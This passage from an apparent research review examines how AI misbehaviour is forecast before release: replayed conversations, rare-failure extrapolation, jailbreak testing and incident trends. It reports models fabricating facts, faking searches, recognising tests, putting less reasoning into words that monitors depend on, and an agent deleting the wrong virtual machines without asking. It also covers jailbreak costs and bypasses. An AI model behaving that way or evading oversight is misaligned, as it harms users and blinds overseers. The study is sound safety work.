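The two results are compatible because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Any method that ranks fabrication near the top and extremism near the bottom will get a high correlation, and reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, does that too. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Correlation also doesn't measure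 constant bias, so forecasts that were all half the real rate would correlate perfectly.

The registered test used a stricter score, the negative log-likelihood. For a forecast rate p and a real rate q, it is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

averaged over the categories, with lower scores being better. A forecast does badly if it made the real outcome look very improbable. Common kinds of misbehaviour count for more, because q multiplies the first term.

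A few categories decided the outcome. The simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts, where it forecast a large fall but the rate rose. Without that category, it would have come out ahead on average. It gained almost as much on lying about tools, where it correctly forecast that the rate would triple, and would have lost by more without that category. Williams and colleagues had also mistakenly registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

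The simulation did somewhat better than the difficult prompts did, giving the better estimate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues had also corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation. The original March forecasts, made before the release, showed no reliable advantage over either the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

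The simulation is most useful when a new model differs from the old one. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The previous model's rates are naturally hard to improve on when little has changed, but a developer who uses them as the forecast can never predict that a release will be worse.

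In the invented gate with the $10 billion incident, the developer could tolerate a true risk between about a quarter of the forecast and 2.2 times the forecast. By that standard, 15 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have been good enough. The other five were all too low, and they were the only forecasts wrong by more than a factor of two. Underestimates like these would make a developer too willing to release.

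### A forecast that was 21 times too low

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but an error this large would be alarming in a forecast of how often a model helps with weapons.

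To find out what had gone wrong, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time, on real conversations from its own release. They could then compare three rates:

- A: GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the original forecast
- B: GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations
- C: GPT-5.4's real rate

The difference between A and B comes from changes in what users asked. B and C use the same model and the same kind of conversations, so the difference between them comes from the simulation's failure to reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. The total error is the product of the two:

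A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, flaws in the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight, since 21 divided by 2.5 is 8.4. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to run ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Behaviour that depends on a browser tool may be especially sensitive to this kind of difference.

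This is encouraging if correct, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart, so users had little reason to change what they asked. The figure of 2.5 could be much higher for a model that can do something new.

Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases, although OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues concluded that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from the whole period.

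The audit for new problems has had one success. A retrospective run on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations showed that it would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues therefore conclude that GPT-5.4 has no new kind of misaligned behaviour that occurs more than about three times in 100,000 replies. Their conclusion assumes that the audit catches any such behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, but the audit's one success, with a fairly common behaviour, is weak evidence for that.

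### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

OpenAI has written that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. To measure this awareness, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and many of these came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

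A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment. It did so in between 1.2% and 26.8% of conversations in the two groups of alignment tests. In simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. This is probably the method's clearest advantage over traditional tests, and the method has it because it uses conversations that real people started.

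### Agents and their tools

Simulation is harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files or sending requests over a network, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the original task. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the second model a record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model, based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second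 model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The 49.5% may slightly overstate the simulator's realism, because the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge, though it also strengthened the judge. In later tests with a newer judge, the simulated version won about 42% of the time. Convincing sessions don't guarantee an accurate misbehaviour rate, but OpenAI reports that when it replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the simulated and real rates matched "just about, within error bars".

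### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations, but outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

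Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, which makes deception harder to identify. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), adds two more models and reports less favourable results. WildChat forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. This is not surprising, since two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside auditor could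 reasonably use WildChat to check for harassment, but not to decide whether a coding agent is safe to release.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This could mean that everyday chats reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll think it could equally mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They also worry that their judge favours OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

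### What the simulation leaves out

The results apply to only some uses of OpenAI's models. Apart from the separate work on coding sessions, Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the developer API, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who declined to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Somebody planning a fraud might well choose a temporary chat or refuse that permission, so misuse is probably less common in the remaining sample than across all use.

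Old conversations also can't contain requests that only a new feature makes possible. If GPT-5.4 had been the first model able to make bank transfers, no replayed conversation with GPT-5.2 would have included a request for one. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after such a large change in a model's abilities. The FDA team's classifier had the same limitation with first-of-a-kind drugs.

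Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages. Estimating the rate of rarer failures requires other methods, which extrapolate from more common ones. A model that writes ten million replies a day could still produce a failure just below that limit nearly 50 times a day.

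### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has begun to publish these forecasts in its system cards, which report a model's tests and risks at release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would break the company's harassment policy without other safeguards. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

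Nobody has been able to properly check OpenAI's April forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the model's real rates of misbehaviour. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had changed its simulation too much since April for a fair comparison. The changes had a large effect on the harassment forecasts. The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, was 8.6 per 100,000 replies, less than a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI found no significant difference on harassment when it simulated both models with the new method, so most of the drop must come from how OpenAI measured harassment rather than from a better model. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by keeping the April version of the grader and running it once more on real conversations. It says it will prioritise such comparisons in future cards.

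The July card reports how closely the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates using that model's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. This comparison tests the simulated environment, which caused the worst errors for GPT-5.4, but not whether OpenAI can forecast what a new model will do with new users.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. Its significance test was lenient enough that about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance. OpenAI judged the rise in sexual content acceptable because the rate was still low. It wrote that the model met its "safety bar" but did not say what rate would have failed.

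One forecast in the July card has been roughly checked against real use. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent for its own staff and forecast that it would take more seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. For example, OpenAI later found through monitoring that a user had asked the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it cleaned out three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI reports that it saw increases "of similar magnitude" to those in the simulation when it monitored real internal use. This is good evidence that the method works for agents, though some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier.

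OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contained a more favourable forecast. Across 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But Astra may have known that some of these tasks were simulated. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That result is reassuring only if Astra writes down its suspicions, and Transformer pointed out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than its predecessors do. It may therefore have recognised more of the tests than its reasoning shows.

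The monitor also depends on that reasoning to recognise misbehaviour. Some of the 20 categories in the ChatGPT study are defined by what the reasoning shows. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of the drop in flags could come from the monitor missing misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could still catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, but would have more trouble with subtle ones, such as deliberately doing poor work. Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the deployment simulation study, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, Transformer reported.

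Comparing the forecast with real use after release would not reveal the grader's mistakes, because OpenAI uses the same grader for both. If the grader misses half of a model's lies in the simulation and half of them in real conversations, the forecast will look accurate. To find the lies it missed, someone would have to check a sample of the replies the grader had passed, using evidence other than the model's reasoning, such as whether files the model claimed to have edited had changed.

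## Can jailbreaks and rare failures be predicted from small tests?

Even a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses. But people send popular models billions of messages, and a billion uses would produce that failure about 100 times.

A clean test does at least limit how common the failure can be. The 3/n rule from drug trials comes from asking how high the failure rate p could be if n tests still had a 5% chance of all going well:

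(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. A developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 10 million. The limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise every failure.

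### Measuring near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, gets more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a good reply nine times and a bad one the tenth. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour.

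A single reply to a request reveals very little about the probability that a model will answer it harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open-weight models on 313 plainly harmful requests. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% when the model gave only its most likely reply to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

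A few queries usually account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and one query has a 10% chance. If users send each query once, that one query accounts for 99% of the expected failures. A forecaster therefore needs to know how likely failure is on the worst queries that users will send but testers have never seen.

### Extending a line

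Take a harmless example, a cooking assistant that should never answer in rhyme. The developer has 1,000 test questions and expects 100,000 from customers. The method of Jones and colleagues then works like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test question, for instance by generating many replies and counting the rhymes.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
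3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of questions that score at least as high. For the worst of 1,000 questions, S is about 1/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points: log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to find the score that one question in n will exceed, ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the ten worst questions lie on a line, with elicitation probabilities from 0.1% for the tenth worst to 1% for the worst. Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.58. For 100,000 questions, log n is 11.51, so the score is −0.72 and the forecast probability is 13%.

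| Number of questions | Score of the worst question | Its chance of producing a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.31 | 26% |

In powers of ten, the 0.1% and 1% are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so increasing the number of questions tenfold divided the exponent by 1.5. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase will divide it by 1.5 again.

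Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a broad class of distributions, the highest of many values follows one of three patterns as the number of values grows. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line in step 4. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it partly by analogy with how language models improve with training. That analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends mostly on how well it has worked.

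Because the forecast depends on only ten questions, luck can change it a lot. If the ten highest probabilities had ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% instead of from 0.1% to 1%, the forecast for 100,000 questions would have been 4% instead of 13%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, using 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries as a test set, then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per topic, which misses every other way of giving the same information.

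They forecast three things. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the new queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when users send every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one bad reply can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. For 10,000 independent queries that each have a 0.01% chance of a bad reply, it is about 63%.

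The baseline was a simpler model that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries shape the forecast as much as extreme ones. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Average log error, straight line | Average log error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

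Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which would be useless for most purposes. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts will be that far off. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, and even a large factor between two tiny probabilities may not matter.

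The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because a forecast that errs on the high side is usually safer for a release decision. The straight line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

More test queries made the straight-line forecasts much more accurate. When the researchers forecast the worst of 10,000 queries, the straight line's log error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000, while the bell curve's fell only from 2.10 to 2.03. They also repeated each forecast of behaviour frequency with 1,000 randomly drawn test sets. Averaging those forecasts cut the log error from 0.80 to 0.38, so about half of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test set. A developer with only one small test set cannot reduce the error this way.

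In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each reply contained a key piece of information. In some cases, no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later one did. The method had forecast 75% of these cases, a figure that doesn't count false alarms. Its average log error for the worst query was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three.

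The method also did well on misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, for roles such as sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as resisting a shutdown. The method's log error for the worst instructions was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no instructions in the test set made the bad answer the more likely one, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are only weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

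None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, because that means extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic chart. But going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold extrapolation, and if the slope is slightly wrong, the forecast error grows with every tenfold step.

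### When the worst queries are of a different kind

The line can give a badly wrong forecast even without an attacker. Suppose one customer in 50,000 pastes a nursery rhyme into the cooking assistant and asks for a matching cake. A test of 1,000 questions has a 98% chance of containing no such request, so the developer fits the line to ordinary questions and forecasts 13%. Among 100,000 customers, about two will paste in a rhyme, and the assistant might have a 90% chance of answering each of them in verse.

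Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real users' prompts that the public WildChat collection marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of this probability for the worst prompt in a larger set was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of 2,050, which is only about eight times as many prompts.

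Their mathematical analysis helps explain why Jones and colleagues had mostly seen overestimates. With a test set of this kind, chance usually makes the fitted line a little too steep, which raises the forecast, while missing a kind of query lowers it. In the misuse experiments, the queries for each topic were generated from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than real people's prompts, and a test set was less likely to miss a whole kind.

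Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until a small test predicts its worst failures. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training also tended to lower the worst-case risk. But it needs a large collection of inputs that includes the rare kinds, so it is unlikely to help with a kind that nobody has thought to collect.

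Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request that weren't meant to trick the model being tested. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 ranged from about one in a million to 19%, depending on the wording. A developer who tests only one wording of each request could therefore misjudge the risk by several orders of magnitude when users word the request differently.

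They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easy test because the random split put paraphrases of nearly every original request in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

Their larger contribution is a method for measuring elicitation probabilities that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the model. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate for the real model. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester couldn't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another estimator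 whose results could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events from prompts and replies alone. The method works towards a rare event in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and so on for six stages. The final event then has a probability of one in a million, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 produce wastefully long replies. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

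### Attackers don't send random queries

All of these forecasts of the worst query assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This is a reasonable approximation for customers asking for recipes, but a poor one for people looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they list adaptive attackers as an open question.

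An attacker learns from each refusal, so successive attempts are not independent random draws. Attackers also share what they find. Suppose one query in a billion gets past a model's safeguards and ordinary users send 10 million queries a day. The successful query would appear about once every 100 days. If someone posts it on a forum and 5,000 people submit it that day, its frequency rises by a factor of 500,000, but its elicitation probability stays the same.

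Attackers can also choose which model to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four models, using the same automated toolkit on each. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. Finding universal jailbreaks across all the domains tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

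With differences this large, a forecast of misuse for one model depends on the safeguards of its rivals. If Grok's developer repaired its safeguards, more attackers might turn to Fable 5, and a forecast based on Fable 5's earlier traffic would be too low even though Fable 5 had not changed.

### What testers found before release

For jailbreaks, forecasting how much effort a skilled team needs to find one is more useful than forecasting whether the team will find one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. Given that record, a forecast that experts will eventually succeed gives a developer almost no information, but models can still differ in how long experts take.

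| Model and domain | Testing effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models, biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| Model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, cyberattacks, public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |

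The institute's testers produced the first three results. The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 result, and SC Media took the Fable 5 figures from the model's system card. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the domains differ and a specialist gets more done in an hour than an average bounty hunter.

Results for one domain also don't carry over to another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability doesn't help much in predicting its resistance either. The institute found that scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work each developer puts into its defences, which a forecaster with inside access could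 observe.

GPT-5.5 also shows how a test result can go out of date before anyone uses it. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute found the jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards.

### What happened after launch

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of heavy testing followed by a public release. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards, including separate AI systems that block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic wrote that its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

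Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The bug bounty results were a reason to expect something like this. Two task-specific jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours is one for every 500 hours, and the public could easily spend 500 hours on attempts on the first day. For universal jailbreaks, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about three per 1,000 hours. If 5,000 people each spent two hours trying in the first week, that limit would allow 30 universal jailbreaks. This calculation overrates the testers by treating every hour as equally productive, since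 outsiders include people with skills and ideas that the bounty hunters lacked.

According to Anthropic, no universal jailbreak had appeared by June 30, and FAR.AI found none with its toolkit in tests it published a month later. People did find narrow jailbreaks quickly, so the tests before release were a good guide to the kinds of jailbreak found in the first weeks. They did not predict how soon a narrow one would cause trouble. It is still unknown whether testing effort predicts survival in general, because only one model here has both a detailed record of testing before release and an independent test afterwards.

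The number of hours spent testing is also a poor measure by itself, because a thousand hours without success shows that a model is hard to break only if the testers were skilled. FAR.AI found that for some models, human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. A developer could make its figure more informative by also reporting how long the same testers took to break an older model with known weaknesses.

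Developers also fix their safeguards after launch, so a jailbreak may not work for long. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. A forecast for the first year would have to predict how quickly people find jailbreaks and how quickly the developer blocks them.

### What would count as a serious jailbreak?

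A forecast that Fable 5 would have no serious jailbreak in its first month could be judged right or wrong depending on who resolves it. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor, but the US government considered it serious enough for export controls. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in classing the finding as minor, though outsiders could check the comparison with weaker models. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic also rejected another researcher's claim to have broken the model, saying that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was public information.

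Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed scale for such disputes. The draft scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. The last of these can change quickly if someone publishes the method, so a forecaster would need to fix both the scale and the scoring date.

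A question about effort would be easier to resolve: "Within 90 days of release, will a named team of outside experts, given 40 hours, find a method that works on more than three quarters of a sealed list of harmful requests?" The developer would have to give the team the same version the public uses, and someone other than the developer would have to grade the replies.

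## Can experts, markets or AI systems forecast harm in the world?

Even a correct forecast of jailbreaks doesn't show how much harm will follow. People have tried to forecast the harm itself by extending past incident counts, multiplying estimates for each step of an attack, asking experts for a probability, and using markets and AI systems. Simple trends have done tolerably well one year ahead. None of these methods has a record on severe harm, and experts' forecasts about AI and biology were often badly wrong when checked against what happened.

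### Extending the incident count

A team at a 2025 hackathon fitted a statistical model to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database and projected that the database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030.

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. It treats each year's total as a random number around an expected value λ, and in its simplest form the logarithm of λ follows a straight line:

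log λ = a + b × (year) + c × (years since 2021)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by a constant percentage. The last term, which is zero before 2021, lets growth speed up in 2021, when the totals began to climb. The team also gave recent years more weight and added a rule to prevent implausible dips. Their median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year.

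The headline figure is a little inflated because the team divided its 90% range for 2030, about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, by its 2024 total of 215. Compared with the team's own forecast for 2025, the increase is 4 to 8 times.

The team tested the model by forecasting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. The forecasts were 91, 120 and 204 incidents, against recorded totals of 98, 149 and 215. They missed by 16 incidents on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that scaled up the recent average. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The team also knew about the acceleration in 2021 when they built the model, which someone forecasting 2022 at the time could hardly have been sure of.

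The 90% ranges contained all three totals, but only because the team had adjusted their width until they did. On average, the ranges were about 1.7 times as wide as the yearly total, so a typical range around 302 could run from about 50 to 550.

The team's forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was also too low, by about a quarter. By August 2026 the database listed at least 399 for that year. A pure Poisson model with an expected value of 302 would put the total between about 268 and 336 in 19 years out of 20, but it assumes that incidents happen independently. Recorded incidents come in clusters, as with the project on Kosovo, so the team sensibly used a wider distribution in their simulations. They forecast 438 incidents for 2026. The database's editors added 365 entries in the nine months to July 2026, a pace of about 490 a year, but many of those entries concern earlier years, so it is too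 soon to score the forecast.

A one-year forecast with a 25% error would be accurate enough for a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire. It doesn't help anyone decide whether to release an AI model, because the forecast total is the same whether or not OpenAI releases GPT-7. The forecast also assumes that people will keep recording incidents as they do now and that growth will not level off.

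### Building an attack out of estimates

To forecast the harm from a particular model, somebody has to work out how the model would cause it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, starts from the same product of attempts, success rate and damage that Anterola and colleagues use. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

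1. Choose a scenario, with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps an attempt must get through, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each of these for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, that has some bearing on each number.
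5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to get a distribution of yearly harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one they worked through most fully, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. These are the estimates without AI:

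| Quantity | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | not given as a single range |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The yearly harm is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

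The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as 65% for moving through the company's network and 80% for encrypting its systems. Murray and colleagues reach the figure of ten gangs by starting with 700 criminal affiliates and assuming that about 200 are organised gangs. They then assume that 40% of these gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that smaller group get in through a software flaw.

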